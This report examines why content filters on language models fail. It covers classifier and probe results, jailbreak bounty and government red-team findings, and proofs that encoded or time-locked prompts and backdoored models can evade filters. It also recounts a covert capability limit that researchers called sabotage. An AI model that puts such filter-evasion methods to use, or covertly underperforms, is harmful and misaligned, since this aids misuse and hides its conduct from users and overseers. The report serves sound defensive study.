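# Limits of content filtering against language-model misuse, and what observing model context would require

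## What does a content filter see, and what is a model's context?

Large language models are programs that produce text, including computer code, in reply to text. The company that runs a model, its provider, offers it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Many people instead use a product that another organisation, the deployer, has built on the provider's model or opened to its staff. Some users want help with fraud, break-ins or weapons, and providers train their models to refuse. People keep finding inputs (jailbreaks) that get past this training, so providers and deployers add content filters. These are programs, usually classifiers, that block or flag text entering or leaving the model. A filter can judge only the text that reaches it, which is often much less than the text that reaches the model.

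### The path of one request

Suppose an accounting firm has given its staff an assistant built on a provider's model, and an employee types, "Write a script that copies every file in the client folder to a remote server each night." *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of such a request into eight stages. The application receives the message (1), looks up which tools the model may use, such as a file search and a command line (2), and sends the model a combined prompt (3). That prompt contains the employee's message, the system prompt (the firm's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation, passages from the firm's documents and perhaps notes saved last week. The model responds with a plan to use a tool, for instance to list the folder's contents (4). The application runs the tool and collects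 the result (5), builds a new prompt that includes it (6), gets a final answer from the model (7) and delivers that answer to the employee (8). The middle stages can repeat many times. A model that works through such a loop with some autonomy is called an agent.

Filters are not among the eight stages. In the standard arrangement, described in *Lecture 18*, notes for a course at MIT (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), an input filter sits between the user and the model to block dangerous prompts, and an output filter sits between the model and the reply to block dangerous outputs. That description covers one prompt and one response. At the accounting firm, however, the model may run five times for one question, and most of what it receives may come from sources other than the user.

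### What the filters read

Filters differ in what they read, even in a conversation with no tools or documents. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs from Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models. An input classifier reads the prompt. An output-only classifier reads the answer without the question, so it can miss an answer in which innocent words stand in for dangerous ones. An exchange classifier first assesses the prompt, then reads the answer alongside the prompt, in batches, as the model produces it. Anthropic moved to the exchange design because some answers make sense only when read with their questions. The first version of that design needed about 50% more compute to run.

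When an application uses tools and documents, what a filter covers depends on its settings. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* documents a filter that Amazon's cloud service offers beside the models it hosts. The filter evaluates user messages and the model's text responses. It does not evaluate tool results, tool descriptions, or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool, and it evaluates the system prompt only where the developer has tagged it. If the developer tags part of a message, most of the checks skip everything outside the tags. In AWS's example, the messages total 72 characters and the filter covers 39.

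AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives decent reasons for narrowing the view like this. The developer wrote the system prompt, the search results come from trusted documents, and the earlier turns may already have gone through the filter. But with all of that advice applied at the accounting firm, the filter receives only one sentence about copying a folder.

Microsoft describes a similar default in the documentation for the classic version of Foundry, its platform for building on models. The filter checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, none of which covers stealing files. It examines documents only if the developer marks them as documents, and then it looks for hidden instructions and for answers that stray from the source. For agents, Microsoft has added checkpoints at the tool call and at the tool's response, both still in preview.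 Developers must include these in the agent's own configuration, which entirely replaces the underlying model's configuration. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence check only on its input and output, so whatever passes between the agent and its tools goes unscanned. AWS's model-level filter has the same gap by design because it covers only prompts and responses. In a security blog post, AWS tells developers to add separate validation for tools.

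### Same words, different context

A model's context is everything it is given when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) included when sampling from the model, and includes system instructions, tools, external data and message history among its parts. Context changes from one call to the next. When a long task nears the context limit, the application may summarise the history and restart from the summary, or remove old tool results. A listing of the client folder that shaped the third call can be gone by the fortieth, so a filter that reads the whole context at the fortieth call would miss it.

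Suppose two people send the sentence about the client folder. The first maintains the firm's computers and wants a nightly backup. Earlier in her session, the assistant retrieved the firm's backup policy, which names the server. The second left the firm in March and has logged in with a former colleague's password. He has already asked which clients are the wealthiest and how long the firm keeps its access logs, and the server is his own. The request and the resulting script are identical in both sessions. The information that distinguishes the backup from the theft is all in the context or outside the system.

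Two measures describe how well a filter does. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. For this sentence the two must be equal. A filter that reads only the sentence flags it with some probability p, whoever sent it, so

recall = P(flag | theft) = p = P(flag | backup) = false-positive rate.

The filter blocks every theft and every backup when p is 1, and none of them when p is 0. A better classifier trained on the same input can't make the two rates differ, because the text is the same in both cases. The filter would need further evidence to block thefts at a different rate from backups.

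The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). Their main example is a phishing email that tells its target about an urgent deadline and asks him to open an attachment. The text of the email is ordinary. The malice is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They initially included non-consensual intimate imagery, but removed it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted has consented.

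A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to the blanket claim. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment, and that deciding which requires care. The dispute is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse has its uses. The distinction is fairly clear for filters, which have something to detect when the text itself is harmful but need evidence from elsewhere when the harm lies in how the text is used.

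In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) tested the usefulness of one piece of that evidence, the purpose for which an organisation deployed an agent. They condensed company policy, the agent's role and its configuration into a profile of permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibitions. A classifier then sorted 887 machine-written interactions with 35 agents into legitimate use, requests outside the agent's job, deliberate repurposing, and attacks. With the agent's raw configuration, it scored 45% on macro-F1, an average across the four classes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With the profile, it scored 79%, and its score on requests outside the agent's job rose from 8% to 76%. So context helps, but it helps much less when it is unsorted. A profile would also expose a travel-booking agent that someone has asked to copy client folders.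 It would not help much at the accounting firm if backups are part of the assistant's job.

### Misuse, injection and straying agents

The client folder could also leave the firm without any misuse by the user. A bookkeeper might ask the assistant to summarise an invoice that contains hidden instructions to upload the folder, and the model follows them. This is prompt injection, and the bookkeeper is one of its victims. The folder could also leave without an attacker, if somebody asks an agent to tidy it and the agent, against its instructions, moves the files to an outside server.

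This report is about misuse, which differs from prompt injection in who causes the harm. In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Stamos describes misuse as "a human using AI as a tool". The two problems overlap, since an injection can be a means to misuse, but they call for different evidence. It helps to know who or what supplied each piece of text, and when, to defend against injection. A defender against misuse needs to know about the person asking and what they are trying to do, since scanning documents for hidden commands does not stop a user who types the command directly.

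### Who can see what

Whether anyone can assemble such evidence depends on what the system records. Observability is how well someone can work out what a system did, and why, from the records it emits. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, which documents a common toolkit for producing such records, defines a log as a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular request. A trace follows one request through every service it touches, with an entry, or span, for each operation. At the accounting firm, a log might show that the assistant ran a command at 2:14 in the morning. A trace would connect the command to the message that prompted it, the folder listing and the model's answer. The system emits logs and traces only if its developers write the code to do so.

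The user sees the first and last of the eight stages, but usually not the system prompt or the documents in between. The deployer can see far more because it writes the instructions, runs the tools and keeps the list of accounts. It could record every stage, but it cannot see what the former employee does in any other product.

An enterprise administrator, who manages a company's access to an AI service, sees what the provider's management tools return. At Anthropic the main tool is the Compliance API, which the customer has to switch on. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, its activity feed shows who did what and when, but not the text of prompts or answers, and with few exceptions it doesn't cover activity from before the customer switched it on. Anthropic's *Compliance API* adds that customers on the enterprise plan can also retrieve chats and session transcripts. For software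 that calls the model with an API key, which is how the accounting firm's assistant would probably work, the Compliance API returns no prompt or response text. Transcripts of sessions on an employee's own machine show what the model was asked and what it returned, but not whether the script then ran or where the files went.

The provider receives the whole context of each call, because the model has to process it. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing. It also often cannot tell whose request it is handling. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and keeps count by customer organisation. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI relies on the deployer to tell end users apart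 by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for each person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a scrambled form of the username or email address, but does not require an identifier, and the code does not carry over between APIs or sessions unless the deployer sends it again. Without an identifier, the firm's backup and the theft reach OpenAI as requests from the same customer, and even with one, the former employee appears as the colleague whose password he has.

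OpenAI's count is a simple stateful monitor, one that keeps evidence from earlier requests, sessions or accounts and uses it when assessing later activity. The filters described above are stateless monitors, which assess each request or conversation on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that reviewing an account's history was a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model, because an account may hold hundreds of queries and an analyst can also use an attack that has already happened as evidence of intent.

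Outside investigators, whether police, academics or a victim's security staff, start with none of this. They have what the attack left behind, such as a record of files going to an unfamiliar server, and must ask the deployer or the provider for the rest. They also have trouble finding out whether the monitoring works. In 2024 AI Snake Oil found no reliable evidence on that because developers disclosed so little. It named one small exception, a blog post about Microsoft's and OpenAI's efforts to disrupt hacking groups that were using language models.

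## How well do the best filters work?

Providers have published far more about their filters since 2024, when AI Snake Oil looked for evidence and found almost none. The fullest account covers Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such weapons are easier to filter for than cyberattacks. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but cyberattackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

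### From a written policy to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The developers start with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training then writes example questions and answers of both kinds. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise forbidden requests in unfamiliar wording. The harmless examples teach it not to flag ordinary chemistry questions. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and retrain the classifier.

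This version used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The answer classifier had to work while the model was still writing, because users expect to see an answer as it appears. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and filed 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. On a sample of their prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety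 training alone. Adding an input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding both input and output classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

This prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The better-known figures come from a later version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Those testers never attacked the later version. It was tested on machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons and blocked 95% of them.

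### Judging the answer with its question

In Anthropic's next round of testing, the output classifier missed disguised answers, and attackers could get past the input classifier by hiding a request inside harmless material. The disguised answers led Anthropic to the exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together. It also helps catch hidden requests, because they often become recognisable once the model starts to answer them.

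Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The exchange classifier had half the rate of the older pair. But testers found only two such attacks against it, so the difference could easily be luck.

To reduce computation, the researchers built a cascade in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The small classifier can flag exchanges more readily because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses even less computation and is explained in the next part. This version escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

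| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the firmest result here. The final version also withstood about 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. But the same paper reports that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty hunters had not found a single jailbreak that answered all eight questions against that system. A bounty programme that turns up no universal jailbreak is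 therefore evidence mainly about attackers with the skill and patience of bounty hunters.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes both correct and mistaken refusals. Recall on live traffic is unknown because no one can count undetected attacks.

### Probes

As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs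 about 8 billion. Probes also make somewhat different mistakes from classifiers that read text, so the two work well together.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes at Google DeepMind on prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Older designs broke down on long inputs, for a reason that is easy to see in the formula. A common design averages the scores of all n tokens:

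f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ holds the activations for token j and w the learned weights. If a request of 100 tokens sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, it contributes one nine-thousandth of the average. A probe of this kind missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs.

Taking the highest score instead of the average causes false alarms on long inputs, because more tokens have a chance to score high by accident. One probe built this way flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. As a compromise, the researchers settled on taking a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and using the highest of those averages. This probe caught 97% of attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of long harmless ones, although they had trained it only on short inputs.

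In other tests, it caught 91% of short attacks, 74% of attacks that built up over several turns and 58% of those that another model had disguised. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a classifier, caught 79% of the disguised attacks but flagged 14% of the harmless security questions. A cascade that passed about 8% of prompts to Flash made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the margins of error are wide. Google has put probes informed by this work into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the filter.

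Agent sessions are also hard to filter because they can run for hours and contain both honest work and an attack. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for such sessions at Reflection AI. The probe carries a running memory from token to token, so its score for a command reflects the messages before it. The training labels mark each request or action separately, so the probe learns which parts of a session are harmful.

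The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7% of the passages at the same setting. The probe's true advantage is probably a little smaller, because a language model wrote the labels and the researchers left out passages it could not decide on, which are likely to be the hard ones. On single requests outside any session, the probe had slightly higher recall than Kimi K3 (79% against 76%) but about twice the false-positive rate (5.7% against 2.9%).

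A false-positive rate of 5% also means that most alarms will be false if malicious sessions are rare. If one session in 1,000 is malicious and a probe catches all of them, then in 100,000 sessions it would raise 100 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The Reflection AI probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which were an easier test, but even at that rate false alarms would outnumber correct ones by more than five to one. Such a flag can justify a closer look at a session, but it would be a poor reason to close an account.

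Detection by both the probe and the language models also weakened as sessions grew longer. Only 29 of the sessions in that comparison reached 128,000 tokens, so the size of the decline at that length is uncertain.

In a final test, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against their model. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted the attacks flagged by the probe as blocked. The attackers had never faced the probe, so they could not adapt to it, but it still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The probe slowed the system only slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, output speed fell by 0.6% if the probe had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% if it shared one.

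### Sending suspect requests to a weaker model

A filter that blocks a harmless request leaves the user without an answer. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which responds more mildly by passing flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifying the user. Its classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

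This changes how sensitive a filter can sensibly be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful request through and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words when

p > C / (C + H).

If H is 99 times C, the provider should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a decent answer from a weaker model cuts C to a tenth of its value, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the weaker model's answer doesn't help an attacker, which is true only for tasks the weaker model can't do.

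Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. At launch, they intervened in just under 5% of sessions and sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology interventions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

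Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the September version. Some of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Writing code to exploit them still triggers the switch.

At first, Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's help with some AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to an Opus model. An attacker can learn from a visible switch that a prompt has set off the classifier, but if the limit is hidden, a researcher may unknowingly trust a bad result.

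### Tests by outsiders

Most of the figures so far come from companies testing their own products. The main independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff attack filters with the providers' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the effort required has changed a good deal. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards with a jailbreak that was already public. A model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. AISI does not name the models, which may or may not come from the same company.

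Protection varies just as much within a single model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), head of the institute's attack team, gave the example of a model that resisted attack for about five hours on biological weapons and 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A provider's best figure for biology is therefore weak evidence of how its model handles fraud. Davies attributed the gains in resistance to investment in defences such as separate classifiers. In a public competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, with capability explaining about 10% of the variation in resistance.

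Tests in 2026 followed the same pattern. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, its team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Fable 5 did better in June, when Anthropic reported that an external bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

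Three days after that launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its filter and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that exploited one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the breach was minor because weaker models could produce the same results. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Officials at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

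Two outside organisations tested Fable 5.1, and the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attack on it. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category. This is a narrower claim than finding no jailbreaks at all, and Anthropic has said that complete prevention is probably impossible.

### The price of an attack

Filters make an attack take more time and effort. With the best ones, an expert needs hours or days for an attack that once took minutes, and a beginner would presumably need much longer. Evading a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who can't check the chemistry can't tell which answers are wrong.

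Small obstacles add up when a project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues considered a hypothetical attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because whatever works for the first step probably works for the rest. Its discoverer can also share it, so only one attacker has to put in the hours of expert work, and others can use the jailbreak until the provider notices and repairs the filter.

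The value of the delay therefore depends on what the provider does with it. Anthropic says it wants jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. AISI describes a longer period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Both benefits depend on the attacker having to get a forbidden answer past the filter in a conversation, as in nearly all of these tests.

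## What do the impossibility proofs show?

Testing can reveal an attack that gets past a filter, but it cannot prove that no such attack exists. Several groups of researchers have instead proved mathematically that perfect filters are impossible under certain assumptions about what the filter can read, how much computing it can use and what kind of model it guards. Each theorem has limited relevance to products that don't meet its assumptions, and none provides an estimate of how often real filters fail.

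### Answers that are programs

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with models that write code. A provider that wants to block malware has to judge what a program would do if someone ran it. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as deleting the user's files.

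The proof builds on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. For any program Q, we can write a second program that first runs Q in isolation, where it can do no damage, and deletes the user's files if Q finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when Q finishes. A filter that judged all such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such filter exists.

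Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to answers of limited length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out how much these limits matter. They define a perfect filter as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that could produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. If no algorithm can, every filter wrongly blocks or passes infinitely many outputs, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

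If outputs have a length limit, a perfect filter exists, because there are only finitely many possible outputs and the filter could be a complete list of the forbidden ones. But for a policy like the one on malware, no general method can produce that list for every length limit. A filter can also judge some programs by running them, provided it can work out in advance how long they could run.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still rarely make one in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. Such a filter exists because a finite set of outputs accounts for nearly all use, so it can pass the permitted outputs in that set and block everything else. The proof doesn't provide a general way to build this filter, but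 it shows that undecidability alone is no reason to expect poor performance in ordinary use.

Attackers are another matter, because they look for the rare mistakes. Suppose a share α of uses come from attackers, each attack succeeds with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 is an attack and half of the attacks succeed, the filter lets an attack through only once in 20,000 uses. If each success costs $1 million, the average loss is still $50 per use. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule for filters state the error rate it tolerates and the pattern of use and kind of attacker it assumes. A rule that a system must "never" produce something harmful may be impossible to meet by inspecting the system's outputs.

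In 1987, Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, but people still use antivirus software. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, published a similar proof about guardrails in May 2026. Using ideas from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, he argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This can only be true of guardrails that let useful requests through, since no prompt can get past a filter that blocks everything. The proof does not provide a way to find the prompts that succeed. Vassilev still advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and repairing their guardrails, until finding the next attack takes more resources than attackers have.

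### A code the filter does not know

The second theorem from Glukhov and colleagues applies to answers of limited length. It assumes, reasonably, that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. It also assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer and that the filter sees only the result. If users may have a code that the filter lacks, the filter has to permit every output or none.

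An example with four strings shows why. Suppose the model can produce only A, B, C and D, and the provider forbids D. A reversible code matches each string with exactly one string, so the recipient can always decode it. The table gives the meaning of each output under four of the possible codes.

| Code | A means | B means | C means | D means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A | B | C | D |
| Swap A and D | D | B | C | A |
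| Swap B and D | A | D | C | B |
| Swap C and D | A | B | D | C |

D appears in every column. When the filter receives A, the user may have the code that swaps A and D. A would then deliver the forbidden content, so the filter has to block it. The same argument applies to B and C. Forbidding one string therefore means blocking all four, and the only other consistent policy is to forbid nothing. The general proof pairs a group of forbidden strings with an equally large group of permitted ones, which is possible whenever both kinds exist.

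The weak step is the word "may". The principle covers a recipient who can decode the text, but the proof applies it to one who might be able to. This makes sense if the provider demands certainty. Most providers have to work with probabilities, and the result then looks quite different. Suppose one user in 1,000 wants D and hides it with a code picked at random from all 24 possible ones, while everyone else openly asks for A, B or C in equal numbers. When the filter sees A, the probability that it stands for D is

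(0.001 × ¼) / (0.001 × ¼ + 0.999 × ⅓) ≈ 0.075%.

That is far below the 1% threshold from the earlier example, so a provider with those costs should let A through.

The theorem does hold for people who use codes. A random code turns each of the four strings into D a quarter of the time, so a filter that blocks D stops a quarter of coded answers, whether or not they hide something harmful. For these users, the filter's recall equals its false-positive rate, as it did for the sentence about the client folder.

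In practice, unless someone has planted the code in the model during training, the user also has to describe it in a prompt, where an exchange classifier could read it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover filters that consider the input and output together, or those that use the model's internal representations, as probes do. They expect combined filters to remain vulnerable for other reasons, including undecidability and the possibility of combining permitted answers into a forbidden one, but the all-or-nothing result doesn't support those arguments.

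The attacker also usually doesn't know the forbidden answer in advance, so he can't choose a code that will turn it into a particular innocent sentence. He needs a general-purpose code, whose output would probably look odd enough for a filter to block it on appearance alone. Later work by a group of cryptographers removes this difficulty, at least in theory, by hiding harmful text inside text that looks ordinary.

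### Time-lock puzzles

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) consider filters that could detect a hidden request if they had enough time. Filters usually have much less computing power than the models they guard, because a large filter would be expensive and slow. For example, Ball and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, with much larger models such as GPT-5. In their lecture notes, Gluch and colleagues add that a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could replace the model, while an untrustworthy one would need its own filter.

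The proofs exploit this gap with a time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". The sender can lock a message quickly. Anyone can open it, but only after carrying out a set number of steps one after another.

A toy version starts with the number 2. Square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the solution is 16. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers would be no faster than one. The sender has a shortcut because she knows that 77 is 7 × 11. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. Euler's theorem lets her replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. In a real puzzle, the number used in place of 77 is far too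 large for anyone else to factor, and the sender can require as many squarings as she likes.

Nobody has proved that outsiders have no shortcut, but cryptographers have relied on similar assumptions for decades. A quantum computer could break this kind of puzzle. Researchers have designed others that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues use the 1996 design in their formal proof and leave other puzzles for future work.

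### Filters on prompts

The main theorem concerns input filters that run much faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a method of writing malicious prompts that get harmful answers from that model and that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

Language models use random numbers to choose between likely next words. In the proof, the attacker's prompt writer replaces those numbers with a locked request. Because the locked request looks random, the resulting prompt looks like an innocent one. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it recovers the numbers from the prompt, takes the time to open the lock and answers the request inside. A filter without that much time cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

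"Much faster" here means that if the model can take t steps for each token, the filter takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters limited to well under a million. A filter a hundredth of the model's size may be far too powerful for the theorem to apply. Size is also a rough measure of the gap, because solving a time-lock puzzle depends on how many steps can be taken in sequence. A small filter that writes out a long chain of reasoning may take more sequential steps than a large model that answers immediately.

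Ball and colleagues built the model in "there exists a model" for the proof, by adding the special mode to an existing one. It behaves like the original on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the change. But the lecture notes by Gluch and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem in concluding that there will always be a way through.

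Ball and colleagues have a good reason for using a constructed model. Someone filtering a model they cannot inspect needs a guarantee that the filter works whatever the model contains, and one counterexample refutes that guarantee. The counterexample matters more to a regulator or customer relying on another company's model than to a provider that trained both the model and the filter and has no reason to add a secret mode.

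An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), concedes that the model may be contrived but notes that contrived attacks have become real before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Quanta Magazine reports that a simpler, practical attack inspired by the theorem has since worked against several deployed products. This is good evidence that attackers can exploit a gap in computing power, though providers can often fix a specific weakness once they know about it.

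Two variants of the theorem cover much stronger filters, including some with more computing power than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model has a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to hide a request. Neither variant needs a time-lock puzzle, but both require a model built to cooperate with malicious users, so they are more relevant to sabotage than to ordinary misuse.

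### Filters on answers

In the input theorem, the constructed model gives its harmful answer openly, so an output filter could still catch it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for output filters, including filters that also read the prompt and have more computing power than the model. For any model, they construct a second one that hides harmful content in ordinary-looking answers. No efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the first model's harmless ones.

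The proof constructs the standard of harm as well as the model. Ball and colleagues describe this standard as the environment's eventual verdict on an answer. Anything locked inside the answer is opened and counts towards the verdict. For ordinary answers, the verdict almost always agrees with the standard they started from. Because both the model and the standard of harm are built for the proof, this theorem has less bearing on deployed models than the one about input filters. It establishes that an answer can be harmful in a way that no filter could recognise at the time. A filter can usually recognise the harm in instructions for making a nerve agent, and Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to identify.

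In the formal proof, the lock takes exponentially many steps to open, so a human recipient could not open it either. Ball and colleagues note that a shorter lock would also work, though only against weaker filters. This version is closer to real misuse. Someone who can leave a computer running for a week has far more time than a filter that has to decide within a second, but would still need a model that locks its answers.

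Their everyday example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company drop clients with certain characteristics. A filter could easily miss the harm because it would have to foresee the plan's consequences. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since the plan contains no lock.

A filter could also paraphrase prompts to try to destroy anything hidden in them. The theorem about such filters uses watermarks, hidden patterns in text that someone with a secret key can detect. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can mark prompts with it, and a model built to detect it will give harmful answers. A filter that makes only edits of that class cannot remove the mark, so it must either reject the prompt or let the attack through. If the filter can't distinguish marked prompts from innocent ones, it can't reject the marked prompts without rejecting innocent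 ones too.

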